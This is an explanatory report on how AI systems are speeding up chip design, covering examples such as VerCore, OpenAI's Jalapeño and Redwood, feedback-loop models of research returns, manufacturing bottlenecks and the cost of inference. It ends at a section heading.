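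VerCore scores 3,261 on CoreMark, a standard test for small processors. Krishna and colleagues compare this with an Intel Celeron sold in 2011, but that chip was made with a much older process. The score per megahertz is a better comparison because it shows how much work a processor does in each clock cycle. VerCore scores 2.2 per megahertz. Ibex, a free processor designed by people, scores about 2.5 in its usual form, though its simpler layout isn't meant for such high clock speeds. VerCore is a competent design of a familiar type, and the language models' training data may have included similar designs.

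The agent's makers reported that it sometimes treated Verilog as ordinary software and once assumed that fewer lines of code would make a circuit faster. It also sometimes produced a much slower processor when the specification didn't limit clock cycles per instruction. The team estimated that a production-ready design would still need 5 to 10 experts, according to IEEE Spectrum's *How agentic AI chip design built a full RISC-V core*.

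Two months later, *Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) described a version that could handle tasks 80 times larger. In 80 hours it designed VerTQ, a circuit that compresses the KV cache and does part of a language model's work directly on the compressed data. The team supplied a short brief, Google's paper on the compression method and existing software for it. VerTQ has 5,129 arithmetic units and would cover about 5.7 square millimetres on a 16-nanometre process. Verkor has laid it out only for an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can rewire after manufacture. The full test on a small language model covered only 64 tokens because the team had too few simulation servers for more.

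The same system designed an adder for FPGAs that runs at a higher clock speed than AMD's standard version but uses slightly more logic. It also designed a very fast encryption circuit after being told to ignore power and area. These examples show that agents can optimise hard for speed, but they are weak evidence about energy efficiency. Krishna and colleagues found that human review had become the main bottleneck.

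| Design | Process | Made in silicon? | Human contribution | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPU-AI (2023) | 65 nm | Yes | Training examples | Like an Intel 486 |
| VerCore (2026) | Academic 7 nm model | No | 219-word specification | Like a simple human-designed processor |
| VerTQ (2026) | 16 nm (estimate) | No | Short brief and the published method | No equivalent for comparison |
| Redwood (2026) | Samsung 8 nm (projection) | No, but runs on an FPGA | Specification by two architects | 3.3× the work per joule of an NVIDIA module (projection) |

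The startup Architect Labs used its AI system to write and verify the design of Redwood, an AI chip for robots and drones, in under two weeks. According to Buntz (2026), in *Startup Architect Labs says its AI-designed chip beats NVIDIA's Jetson Orin Nano*, the company projects that Redwood will run 1.75 times as fast as NVIDIA's module on about 47% less power, or about 3.3 times the speed per watt. The company compared measurements of NVIDIA's module with a model of Redwood, which hasn't been built yet. A specialised chip should also beat a general-purpose module at its own task, whoever designs it. NVIDIA's next version of the module, due in 2027, will use 40% less power for the same performance.

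The largest gain comes from Frostbite, a processor with a new architecture designed by a startup's AI agents. *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims* (Downing, 2026) reports that Frostbite achieved 4.59 times the performance per watt of an in-order core, the simplest common type of processor. On the 15 test programs without AI tuning, it achieved 3.83 times. All the tests took place before manufacture.

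People still make the main decisions in most of these projects. In *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026), a person set the goals, suggested major features such as executing instructions out of order, approved the work and chose when to stop. The agents did the detailed design and testing, running 115 simulations and producing 40 versions for an FPGA.

Small teams may benefit most. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes how one person, working evenings and weekends, directed a group of agents and sent a small verified design for manufacture within five weeks. The design went on a "shuttle", a production run in which many customers split the cost of the masks.

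### What did OpenAI's Jalapeño owe to AI?

OpenAI worked with Broadcom, which helps other companies turn their designs into silicon, to design Jalapeño, a full-size AI chip for inference. When OpenAI (2026) announced the chip in June, it said that going from initial design to tape-out took nine months. That figure depends on what counts as the start of the design. *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (ServeTheHome, 2026), a report on OpenAI's conference talk, counts the nine months from the first RTL code and dates the architecture concept to late 2024. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026) dates the tape-out to November 2025, about 16 months after OpenAI began hiring the team.

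Nine months is accurate for the time from first code to tape-out, but the project took about a year from concept. The usual 18 to 36 months includes architecture, so the fairer comparison is 12 to 16 months, which is still very fast for a company's first chip.

OpenAI credits its models with speeding up only "parts of the design and optimization process". It also credits Broadcom's experience and close work between its hardware and software engineers. Shan and colleagues take the schedule as evidence that AI accelerates chip design, but they also mention heavy spending, practical design choices and an excellent team. Without a similar project that didn't use AI for comparison, nobody can tell how many months the models saved.

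The effect on the chip is easier to measure. OpenAI told Shan and colleagues that AI had reduced the area of the matrix units, which do most of the arithmetic, by 10%, and that of the vector units by 8%. ServeTheHome also mentions a 56% improvement in one 16-bit multiplier, but doesn't specify whether this was in power, speed or area. If AI had shrunk the entire chip by 10%, the same silicon would hold 11% more circuits, equal to about four months of progress at the usual 30% to 40% yearly gain in price-performance.

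OpenAI's *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports much bigger advantages. On three open models, the chip did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as NVIDIA's GB200 or GB300. Much of the gain probably comes from newer manufacturing and memory. Shan and colleagues consider Rubin the better comparison because it has the same type of memory and a similar manufacturing process.

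Jalapeño and Rubin have about the same peak efficiency with 4-bit numbers. Jalapeño performs 1.9 × 10¹³ FLOP/J at its rated speed, while Rubin performs 1.5 × 10¹³ at 2.3 kilowatts and 1.9 × 10¹³ at its lower setting of 1.8 kilowatts. Jalapeño still produced more tokens per megawatt than Rubin in early tests, mainly because its architecture wastes less time moving data. OpenAI doesn't attribute that architecture to its models.

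Jalapeño's advantage is also smaller per dollar. Shan and colleagues found that Jalapeño and Rubin produce almost the same number of tokens per dollar, although Jalapeño wasn't yet using a software technique that could cut its cost several-fold. Jalapeño's cost is low partly because Broadcom's profit margin is lower than NVIDIA's.

Futurum Group's *Jalapeño in Nine Months* warned in June that the chip had reached tape-out in nine months but would take longer to become a product, because testing, manufacturing and software still had to follow. In August OpenAI had only engineering samples. It plans to start using the chip by the end of 2026, and Shan and colleagues expect most of the production to come in late 2027. At least a year will therefore pass between tape-out and significant use.

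That delay limits what faster design can achieve. Krishna and colleagues expect agents to cut design time for even the most complex chips to between three and six months. If design now takes 24 months and the later steps take 12, this would shorten the whole project by about half, from 36 months to between 15 and 18.

### What has Ricursive Intelligence shown?

Goldie and Mirhoseini, who led AlphaChip, founded Ricursive Intelligence to build AI that designs better chips for AI. According to Huxiu, the company raised $300 million in January 2026 at a valuation of $4 billion. It aims to make chip design much faster and let many more companies have their own chips.

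Ricursive Intelligence's main public result is a language model. *Introducing Ripple-65B Preview, a Frontier Open-Weight Model* describes a model with 65 billion weights that cost $32 million to develop and performs well on coding tasks. An internal version runs the company's chip-design platform, where coding ability helps with writing Verilog and operating design tools. The announcement gives test scores and training costs but no measurements of a chip. It is evidence that the company can train a good model cheaply, but it doesn't yet show that the company's chips are better than others.

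In September 2026, OpenAI agreed with Synopsys, an established supplier of chip design tools, to develop GPT-Synopsys, a model that will operate those tools directly and revise a circuit in response to their measurements. This could be valuable because chip companies own most records of real designs and the mistakes in them, so general models have had little chance to learn from them.

### Faster software on the same chips

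Some of the best-known computing gains from AI required no new hardware. AlphaEvolve found a way to run one of the main calculations for training Google's Gemini models 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%. At OpenAI, AI-written code for selected parts of a model running on the Jalapeño chip was 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as code written by experts. If those parts took 60% of the running time and became 1.65 times as fast, the whole model would run about 1.3 times as fast.

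That is a bigger gain than the 10% reduction in circuit area, and operators can get it without buying a new chip. But such gains can only bring a chip up to its rated speed. They also count as algorithmic efficiency, so they don't belong in a hardware forecast.

This distinction is slightly less clear for Jalapeño. Its engineers expected AI to write the code, so they chose a layout that can run very fast but is tedious to program. With Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the team got three open models running well on the chip within two months. AI coding may therefore let companies build chips that were previously impractical.

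### How large are the gains?

| AI system | Stage | Improvement in the chip | Change in design time | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip | Layout | Wires 3–6% shorter in selected blocks | Months to under 6 hours per block | TPUs in use |
| AlphaEvolve | Logic | Probably none beyond existing tools | No figure | Adopted for a future TPU |
| NVCell | Layout | Equal or better components | 80 engineer-months to one night | NVIDIA's account |
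| PrefixRL | Logic | One adder 25% smaller | No figure | Related circuits in NVIDIA GPUs |
| Jalapeño | Logic | Matrix units 10% smaller, vector units 8% | 9 months from first code to tape-out | Working samples |
| Design Conductor | Architecture to layout | None shown | 12 to 80 hours for small designs | Simulation |
| Redwood | Logic and verification | 1.75× speed on 47% less power | Under 2 weeks | Projection from an FPGA |
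| Frostbite | Architecture | 3.8–4.6× performance per watt | No figure | Tests before manufacture |

Only design time has improved at least tenfold, and only for particular tasks or small designs. No measured improvement in a manufactured chip has come close to doubling its performance per watt. Redwood and Frostbite might, but they have not yet been manufactured. Small gains could also add up if each generation of chips helps to design the next.

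Cheaper design would do little to lower the price of the most popular AI chips. If a company spends $400 million on a design and sells a million chips, the design adds $400 to the cost of each one, or about 1% of the price of an H100. If it sells only 10,000 chips, the design adds $40,000 to each. Cheaper design would therefore matter most for specialised chips with few buyers, including chips that have one model's weights wired in.

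*AI+HW 2035* (Chen, Cong and colleagues, 2026), a roadmap by academic and industry researchers, sets a goal of making AI 1,000 times more efficient in ten years, partly through AI-driven design. Efficiency would have to double every year, whereas chips at fixed precision have recently become 1.3 times more efficient each year. Better chip design would have to supply only part of the improvement, because the goal also includes gains from more efficient AI models and new kinds of memory.

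### Transistors, materials and manufacturing

Ho and colleagues estimate that most of the remaining gains come from using less energy per switch, but nearly all the systems above only arrange transistors and wires that the factory already offers. AI has so far done more to speed up manufacturing research than to produce better transistors.

One example is lithography, in which a factory projects light through a mask to print a pattern on silicon. The light blurs small shapes, so engineers distort the mask so that the pattern prints correctly. Calculating these distortions for a single mask could take two weeks. In 2023 NVIDIA introduced cuLitho, software that does the work about 40 times as fast by running it on GPUs, and the chip maker TSMC later adopted it. NVIDIA then added an AI model that produces a nearly correct mask for the older method to finish, which doubled the speed again. Most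 of the gain therefore came from faster computers rather than from AI.

Factories also have to find the right settings for hundreds of manufacturing steps. In *Human–Machine Collaboration for Improving Semiconductor Process Development* (2023), Keren Kanarik and colleagues at Lam Research, which makes factory equipment, had engineers and algorithms compete in a simulated factory to find the gas flows, power levels and temperature for etching a deep, narrow hole. Each test cost money. The best engineer reached the target for $105,000. Algorithms that started from scratch rarely did better, because they wasted tests on hopeless settings. When the engineer did the early work and an algorithm did the fine-tuning, the cost fell by about half.

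New materials could eventually matter more. In 2023, Google DeepMind's GNoME predicted 2.2 million new crystal structures and rated about 380,000 of them as stable. Some have thin layers like graphene, which might be useful in electronics. But the materials scientists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the results in 2024 and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. A promising material also has to withstand the heat and chemicals of a chip factory and work in billions of transistors at once. Intel began using hafnium-based insulation in its transistors in 2007, roughly a decade after researchers started serious work on it.

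## Could AI-designed chips approach the physical limits quickly?

AI has so far shortened chip design much more than it has improved the finished chips. The case for rapid progress is mostly about what would happen once AI could do nearly all the research that goes into a chip. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, set it out for Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI. Applied to chips, their argument has four premises:

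1. Chips are far from the physical limits. Forethought estimates that there is room for a 200-fold gain within CMOS and several more orders of magnitude beyond it.
2. Research moves chips towards those limits.
3. Once AI can do this research, it can supply far more of it than people do.
4. Better chips run more or better AI, which does still more research.

If all four are true, chips could improve faster and faster until they get close to a limit.

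Davidson and colleagues call this feedback the chip technology loop. It covers all the intellectual work at companies such as NVIDIA, TSMC and the factory equipment maker ASML. They distinguish it from a software loop, in which AI improves its own algorithms and training data, and a chip production loop, in which AI and robots build more chips and factories.

| Loop | Main delay in each cycle | Chance that it speeds up by itself | Room for improvement |
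|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Training a new model (about 3 months) | 50% | 12 orders of magnitude |
| Chip technology | Adapting factories and making the new chips (many months) | 65% | 6 orders |
| Chip production | Building factories (years) | 80% | 5 orders, with energy collected on Earth |

The three researchers call these numbers very rough, and the probabilities don't account for regulation, conflict or other human obstacles. They expect AI to take over software research first, because AI companies can produce the training data themselves. In chip research, much of the skill passes from expert to apprentice outside the AI companies, and many experiments are physical.

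Ray Solomonoff in 1985 and Hans Moravec in 1999 wrote equations for AI labour speeding up Moore's law (Ord, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, 2026). A weak form of this feedback loop already exists, because better chips run better chip-design tools (*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, 2026). It has not caused runaway progress, but it has always depended on human researchers, whose number doesn't grow when chips improve.

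### When does the loop speed up?

Let A be the efficiency of chips and R all the research that anyone has ever done on them. The usual model is

A ∝ Rʳ

so each doubling of cumulative research gives r doublings of efficiency. If AI does all the research, and the number of AI researchers grows in proportion to A, then research accumulates at a rate of

dR/dt ∝ A ∝ Rʳ

Suppose r is 2. After one doubling of cumulative research, chips are four times as good. The next doubling requires twice as much research, but four times as many AI researchers are working on it, so it takes half as long. If r is ½, chips are 1.4 times as good after the first doubling, and the next doubling takes 1.4 times as long. The loop speeds up by itself when r is greater than 1 and slows down when r is less than 1.

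Economists usually split r into two parts:

dA/dt = δ × Lᵏ × A¹⁻ᵝ

L is the number of researchers and δ is their basic productivity. The exponent k (usually written λ) is below 1 if researchers working at the same time duplicate each other's work. β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, defines r as k/β. If L grows in proportion to A, the right-hand side contains A to the power 1 + k − β, and this exponent exceeds 1 exactly when r does.

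### Why do both sides cite the same study?

The best-known evidence comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017). The paper divides total research spending at 30 chip companies and 11 equipment makers by the wage of a skilled worker to get an effective number of researchers. That number rose 18-fold from 1971 to 2014, while the number of transistors on a chip kept growing at about 35% a year. Each researcher's contribution to the growth rate therefore fell by 6.8% a year, halving about every ten years. Estimates of the increase in researchers range from 8-fold to 26-fold, depending on how much of each company's spending counts as chip research.

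Sceptics think progress in the field depends on a constantly growing workforce. If research productivity keeps halving every ten years, a single tenfold increase in research effort would maintain the old pace for only about 34 years. AI could use the same increase to speed up progress, but its effect would then run out sooner.

Optimists look at how much the extra researchers achieved. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short comment on the study, points out that 25 doublings since the early 1970s made chips 32 million times as dense. The next doubling, from 32 million to 64 million, unsurprisingly needs many more people than the first. In Bloom and colleagues' figures, density doubled about 22 times while research effort doubled 4.2 times, or 5.2 density doublings for each doubling of effort. That ratio is 7.2 with the lowest count of researchers and 4.6 with the highest.

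The same curve is consistent with progress slowing down or speeding up. If r is about 5, chips become more than 30 times as good by the time a fixed group of researchers needs twice as long for each doubling. Progress would therefore slow with a fixed number of human researchers. But chips 30 times as good could run 30 times as many AI researchers, which would more than make up for the added difficulty. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites the 18-fold figure and says that automated research might outweigh it, but that this is still unclear.

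### How large is r for chips?

Tom Davidson's 2023 draft, *Takeoff speeds report*, extends Bloom and colleagues' data and compares cumulative research spending with computing per dollar. If both grow exponentially, r is the ratio of their growth rates.

| Period | Growth in FLOP/s per dollar | Growth in cumulative research | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 to 2008 | 61% | 8.5% | 7.1 |
| 2008 to 2018 | 23% | 5.4% | 4.3 |
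| GPUs only, 2006 to 2022 | 28% | 5.4% | 5.2 |

These are continuous growth rates, so 28% means a gain of 1.32× a year. The same method works for energy efficiency. The recent gain of 1.34× a year is a continuous rate of 29%. Dividing that rate by 5.4% gives an r of 5.4.

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, adjust this figure for a world in which AI does the thinking. They assume human thought makes up 60% of research inputs and equipment the rest, which lowers r from 5 to 3. They then double it to 6, because better chips can also train more capable AI and not just run more copies. Falling returns over time bring it down to 4. They lower it again because some experts believe present technology is near its limits, but they still consider it "comfortably above 1".

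The doubling from 3 to 6 is the most doubtful step, because it depends on whether more capable AI is also better at chip research. Without it, the same adjustments give an r of about 2. The historical figure may also overstate the effect of chip research. Manufacturers learn from producing more chips, and materials science and other fields contribute ideas the chip industry never paid for. Davidson notes that counting all computing and electronics research would raise the spending figure from $80 billion to about $400 billion a year. If chip research caused only half of the past gains, r falls from 2 to 1. The case for acceleration is therefore reasonable, but less secure than it would seem from a starting figure of 5.

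A loop with an r below 1 can still speed up when combined with others, because the r values add. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple simulation in which fully automated software research and only 5% automation elsewhere produced a "singularity" within six years. A singularity here means that growth in the equations becomes infinite, which can't happen in reality. The economists Trammell and Korinek are more cautious about research. In their review of growth models, automating production raises growth dramatically, but automating research may not do so by itself.

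### How long would a 130-fold gain take?

Closing the 130-fold gap between NVIDIA's B200 and Ho and colleagues' 16-bit CMOS ceiling takes seven doublings, or about 17 years at the recent pace. With an r of 5.4, it requires 130^(1/5.4), or about 2.5 times, today's cumulative research. The new research needed is therefore 1.5 times everything done so far. One year of present research adds 5.4% to the total, so this is 27 years' worth at today's rate. (It takes only 17 years in practice because spending keeps growing.)

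If AI multiplies the rate of research by m, the time needed is

years = (130^(1/r) − 1) ÷ (0.054 × m)

The table gives the results assuming no other constraint. In the last column, research starts at ten times today's rate and then grows in proportion to chip efficiency, which assumes that every improvement immediately reaches every chip.

| r | Research needed, at today's rate | 10× research | 100× research | 10× research, growing with efficiency |
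|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.4 | 27 years | 2.7 years | 3 months | 5 months |
| 3 | 75 years | 7.5 years | 9 months | 11 months |
| 2 | 190 years | 19 years | 1.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 1 | 2,400 years | 240 years | 24 years | 9 years |

The value of r matters about as much as the amount of AI research. With an r of 2, progress wouldn't be faster than it is now even with ten times as much research, unless better chips kept increasing the number of researchers. Duplicated work would also slow progress. If doubling the number of researchers working at one time raises output by only 68% (k = ¾, a value that Bloom and colleagues test), the times in the first row rise from 2.7 years to about 4 years and from 3 months to 9 months.

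A sudden increase in research would speed up progress sooner than a gradual one. Davidson calculates that if annual research spending began to grow at 17% a year instead of 5%, computing per dollar would take more than ten years to reach its new, faster growth rate, because most of the cumulative research would still be work done before the change. AI that could immediately do ten times as much research would avoid most of that delay.

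### What if each generation takes a minimum time?

A wafer, the silicon disc on which chips are made, takes roughly three months to pass through an advanced factory. Engineers developing a new manufacturing process need the results of one batch to decide what to change in the next. They can test many variations at once, but having a hundred times as many researchers couldn't cut a wafer's processing time to a day.

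New processes therefore arrive slowly. TSMC began volume production on its 5-nanometre process in 2020, its 3-nanometre process at the end of 2022 and its 2-nanometre process at the end of 2025. New chip designs that use an existing process arrive faster. Davidson and colleagues say a factory can start making one within weeks, although OpenAI's Jalapeño chip takes at least a year to go from finished design to significant use.

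The 130-fold gain probably requires both new designs and new processes. Suppose better designs provide a factor of 10 by using fewer switches per operation, and new processes provide a factor of 13 by using less energy per switch. Suppose also that each generation of designs takes at least one year, each new process takes at least two, and each can at most double efficiency. Four generations of designs would then take four years, and four new processes would take eight, plus a year to get chips made with the last one into use. Engineers can work on designs and processes at the same time, so the total is nine years.

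The time is nine years with either 10 or 100 times as much research. At ten times today's rate and an r of 5.4, the research for each doubling takes three to seven months, so factories limit the pace of progress. That pace then depends on how much each new process improves chips and how quickly the next one can follow.

| Largest gain per process | Minimum time per process | Years to reach the ceiling |
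|---|---|---|
| 1.4× | 2 years | 17 |
| 2× | 2 years | 9 |
| 2× | 1 year | 5 |
| 13× | 2 years | 4 |

The top row is closest to current practice. TSMC advertises 25% to 30% lower power for its 2-nanometre process than for its 3-nanometre one at the same speed, an energy efficiency gain of about 1.4×. At that rate, AI would save no time compared with the recent trend. In the bottom row, researchers skip every intermediate process, and the four years come from the chip designs.

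AI would therefore have to make the steps larger or shorter. Accurate simulation could replace some test batches, and choosing experiments better could make the others more useful. The Lam Research study, in which an algorithm helped halve the cost of finding an etching recipe, supports this a little, but it covered only one of hundreds of manufacturing steps. Many defects appear only when a factory makes chips in large numbers, which is a good reason to doubt that engineers could skip several processes at once.

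Ord shows that a minimum time per cycle also rules out growth that becomes infinite at a finite date, which would require the cycle time to fall rapidly towards zero. If each cycle takes a year, chips can go through only ten rounds of improvement in ten years, however large each improvement is. This is less of an obstacle to reaching the CMOS ceiling, because a few large improvements would be enough to close a gap of seven doublings.

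### Can factories and equipment keep up?

New chips add to the supply of AI researchers only after factories have made many of them. Davidson and colleagues estimate that making as many AI chips as already exist takes about 12 months, based on how quickly NVIDIA's sales have doubled. A large improvement shortens the delay. If a new chip is ten times as good, making a tenth as many chips as already exist would double total capacity. That would take about two months at full production, but reaching full production would take longer than two months.

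Equipment is a harder constraint. Only ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that factories use to print the finest patterns, and it makes a few dozen a year. If a new process needs a better machine, ASML has to design, build and install it before production can begin. The machine's parts come from specialised suppliers with their own factories. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, represents these constraints as extra costs for expanding computing capacity quickly.

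Davidson and colleagues reply that AI would first work on the improvements with the shortest delays, such as new chip designs that existing factories can make. Those gains would then help it shorten the longer delays, for example by finding faster ways to build factories. This is plausible for the part of the gap that depends on design. It is less convincing for energy per switch, where most of the room for improvement remains, because even the first improvements there would require new processes and equipment.

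### Diminishing returns near the ceiling

An r estimated from decades of steady progress can't stay the same all the way to a physical limit. Davidson's model therefore lowers r towards zero as chips approach the limit. To see how much this could matter, suppose that r falls in proportion to the number of doublings left:

r = 5.4 × (doublings left ÷ 7)

An 11-fold gain, half of the seven doublings, then takes 16 years of research at the present level instead of 10. A 65-fold gain, which leaves chips a factor of two below the ceiling, takes 88 years instead of 21. With ten times as much research and no minimum times, chips would improve 11-fold in less than two years but take nearly nine to improve 65-fold, and they would never quite reach the ceiling.

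The first factor of ten is thus much easier than the second. It may also be most of the available gain, since Frank and Edwards expect conventional CMOS to improve only about tenfold. A lower limit leaves less to gain, but it also puts chips closer to the point where returns fall steeply. The decline in Davidson's estimates of r, from 7.1 before 2008 to 4.3 in the following decade, could be an early sign of this. Davidson replies that the method already allows for ideas becoming harder to find, and that a new kind of technology might improve faster than the old one.

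### Is thinking what limits chip research?

Research also needs laboratories, test chips and computers for simulation. Davidson's report assigns 30% of hardware research costs to equipment, so the condition for acceleration becomes r × (1 − 0.3) > 1. An r of 5.2 gives 3.6, which meets the condition. In this formula, extra thinking can always make up for missing equipment, though less and less effectively. If equipment stays fixed, 100 times as much thinking increases the total research effort only 25 times.

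The result is very different if no amount of thinking can replace certain tasks. Suppose that 30% of the time in a research project goes to experiments that AI can't shorten. If AI does everything else s times as fast, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 ÷ (0.3 + 0.7/s)

Research then goes 2.7 times as fast when s is 10 and only 3.3 times as fast when s is 100. The 27 years of research needed for the 130-fold gain would take 10 years with the slower AI and 8 with the faster one. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025), which of these cases applies depends on the share of research tasks that AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how strongly the remaining tasks limit overall progress. Nobody has measured all three for chip research.

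AI may also take over more of the remaining tasks. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues find that if this happens quickly enough, such bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth. In chip design, the next bottleneck would probably be checking ideas. *Computer Architecture's AlphaZero Moment* (2026) argues that once AI makes new chip architectures plentiful, success will depend on systems that can evaluate thousands of them a week. Better chips speed up the simulations used for this, but not tests that require making a wafer.

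AI systems that do chip research need computing power. Davidson estimated that matching one human brain would cost about $10 an hour, assuming this takes 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and using the rental price of an NVIDIA A100. The chip industry spent about $80 billion on research in 2022. If $50 billion of that paid for people at $150,000 each, it employed about 330,000 researchers. Using AI to do ten times as much work as they did, at 2,000 hours a year for each human equivalent, would cost $66 billion a year, and a hundred times as much would cost $660 billion. The industry could afford a tenfold increase, but a hundredfold increase would require cheaper AI. That might take only a year or two if AI prices keep falling as fast as they have, provided that AI can do the work at all.

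### Energy efficiency or computing per dollar?

The argument also combines two measures. Davidson and colleagues estimate r from computing per dollar, but Forethought measures the distance to the physical limits in operations per joule. One can improve a lot while the other barely changes.

Suppose engineers cut a chip's energy per operation tenfold without changing its speed or price. An AI company with a fixed supply of electricity could run up to ten times as many AI researchers, if it could buy enough chips. A company with a fixed budget could run at most about 16% more, because energy makes up 5% to 15% of its costs and a tenfold cut would save at most about 14% of them. The loop is therefore strong for energy efficiency only where electricity, rather than money, limits how much AI a company can run.

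The low voltages that save the most energy also make chips slower, so more chips are needed to do the same work. At present prices, AI researchers told to get the most computing per dollar would therefore often choose a different design from those told to save energy. Unless chips become much cheaper to manufacture, a successful loop could make computing much cheaper while leaving energy efficiency well short of the CMOS ceiling.

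### Beyond the CMOS ceiling

AI could plausibly cut the time it takes ordinary CMOS to approach its physical limits from 17 years or more to 5 to 10. This assumes that AI can do most chip research, that new manufacturing processes can bring larger gains than they do today, and that there is demand for the most energy-efficient chips. A tenfold gain could arrive sooner, since much of it could come from better designs made in existing factories.

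Gaining the several orders of magnitude beyond that would require a different kind of circuit. At Ho and colleagues' 4-bit ceiling, a chip would use about 600 times less energy than the Landauer limit for a chip that erases every gate's output. Chips that waste the energy of their barriers could gain only about a factor of six. The other factor of 100 requires adiabatic circuits, which have so far cut energy use by less than half in silicon.

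The model is a poor guide to how quickly chips could approach the physical limits, because researchers measured r while improving one family of transistors, and r doesn't account for the work needed to replace that family. The best present chips are 5.5 orders of magnitude, or 18 doublings, from the gate-level Landauer limit. With an r of 5.4, the model estimates that closing this gap would take about 170 years of research at today's rate, 17 years at ten times that rate and less than 2 at a hundred times. NNCTA, an American network that assesses critical technologies, reports that possible successors to CMOS exist, but that many are at an early stage and need substantial research.

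AI could help a lot with the search by studying many candidate materials and devices at once, and an immature technology may have easy improvements left. But the best candidate would still have to go through every slow stage in turn, from making the material reliably to building the equipment and the factories. Intel took roughly a decade to switch to hafnium-based insulation, which changed only one material in a familiar transistor. Even if AI halved that time, three successive changes of the same difficulty would take about 15 years.

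## How far could the price of inference fall?

Electricity is only 5% to 15% of the cost of running AI chips, so a chip that used no energy at all would seem to save its owner 15% at most. It can save much more if it also does more work. A chip turns nearly all of its energy into heat, and a cooling system can remove only so much heat per second. Designers therefore work within a power limit, such as 1,000 watts for NVIDIA's B200, and the chip's top speed is

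operations per second = power × operations per joule

If engineers double a chip's operations per joule and keep its power the same, the chip runs twice as fast, and its owner spreads the purchase price over twice as many tokens.

Data centres also have a fixed supply of power and cooling. The cost of an operation is therefore

(fixed cost per kilowatt-hour used + price of electricity) ÷ operations per kilowatt-hour

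A Rubin chip with its share of the rack costs about $27,100 a year and uses 2.5 kilowatts. For each kilowatt-hour, the owner pays $1.24 for hardware and 8 cents for electricity. Doubling efficiency at the same power halves both costs per computation. When chips are scarce, power is worth even more. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives a rent of $9.52 an hour for a B200 in late November. If the chip and its supporting equipment draw two kilowatts, the owner earns almost $5 in rent per kilowatt-hour.

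### When does better efficiency fail to cut costs?

If a chip's arithmetic circuits are already busy on every clock cycle, using less energy makes the chip cooler but no faster. To turn the saved power into more work, it needs a faster clock or more circuits. Clock speeds have barely changed in twenty years, and the industry's roadmap projects that operations per square centimetre will rise only about 15-fold between 2022 and 2037. A chip that became 130 times as efficient but held only 15 times as many circuits would be 15 times as fast and use about a ninth of the power. Lower voltages would reduce that speed.

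Manufacturers could get around this by using more silicon. According to Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half*, the two large pieces of logic silicon in a B200 cost only $900. NVIDIA could afford to add more and run them slowly, although it would need more packaging and more of TSMC's limited factory capacity.

Memory is a tighter limit. In Epoch AI's example of a rack running Kimi K2.6, each answer takes about 1.5 milliseconds of the rack's arithmetic and 0.5 milliseconds to read the user's own record from memory. If arithmetic took no time and thousands of users shared each read of the weights, the rack could produce at most three times as many answers. Real racks reach a smaller share of their rated memory bandwidth than of their rated arithmetic speed, so the two times are closer to 2.3 and 1.7 milliseconds, which reduces the largest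 possible gain to 1.4-fold.

Software can relax the memory limit. In speculative decoding, a small model predicts several tokens ahead and the main model checks them all in one pass, so each read from memory yields more tokens. Epoch AI estimates that this triples the speed of writing an answer and, once the time spent on prompts is included, raises a rack's total output 1.6- to 2-fold. With a third as much memory reading per token, perfect arithmetic could raise output about fourfold. Making arithmetic 130 times as efficient would therefore cut the cost of an answer by a factor of 1.4 to 4, unless memory improved too.

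### What does the electricity for a token cost?

A model with 100 billion active weights needs 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token. A B200 can do 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations per second. At 30% of that speed and full power, it processes about 3,400 tokens per second and uses 0.3 joules per token. A million tokens take 0.08 kilowatt-hours of electricity, which costs 0.8 cents at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. With 4-bit numbers, the chip is four times as fast, and the electricity costs 0.2 cents.

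It's hard to find a market price for a model with exactly 100 billion active weights, because companies don't disclose the sizes of the best-known models. Kimi K2.6 has about 32 billion active weights and costs $4 per million output tokens. If price rises in proportion to active weights, a model with 100 billion would cost $12.50. GPT-5.5, which Epoch AI thinks is significantly larger than Kimi K2.6, costs $30.

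The $12.50 price is about 1,500 times the cost of the electricity used for the arithmetic. The table shows one way to account for the difference.

| Cost included | Factor | Total per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity for the arithmetic | | $0.008 |
| Hardware, building and staff | 18× | $0.15 |
| Processing the prompt | 9× | $1.36 |
| Chips idle half the time | 2× | $2.70 |
| Everything else, including profit | 4.6× | $12.50 |

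The factor of 18 comes from Ibarra and colleagues' estimate that a large company pays $1.84 an hour to own and run a chip of this generation, of which about 10 cents is electricity. The factor of nine assumes 8,000 tokens of prompt for every 1,000 tokens of answer. This is on the high side, because sellers charge separately for prompts and can often reuse earlier work on the same text. The figure for idle time is only a guess.

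The last factor covers longer prompts, which slow the chips down, and the costs of developing models and finding customers. A 50% gross margin would account for a factor of two. Epoch AI guesses that Moonshot sells Kimi K2.6 close to cost, so long prompts probably explain most of the difference for that model. If the seller does all the arithmetic with 4-bit numbers, its costs are a quarter of those shown, and the last factor rises from 4.6 to 18.

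### The same model on a chip at the CMOS ceiling

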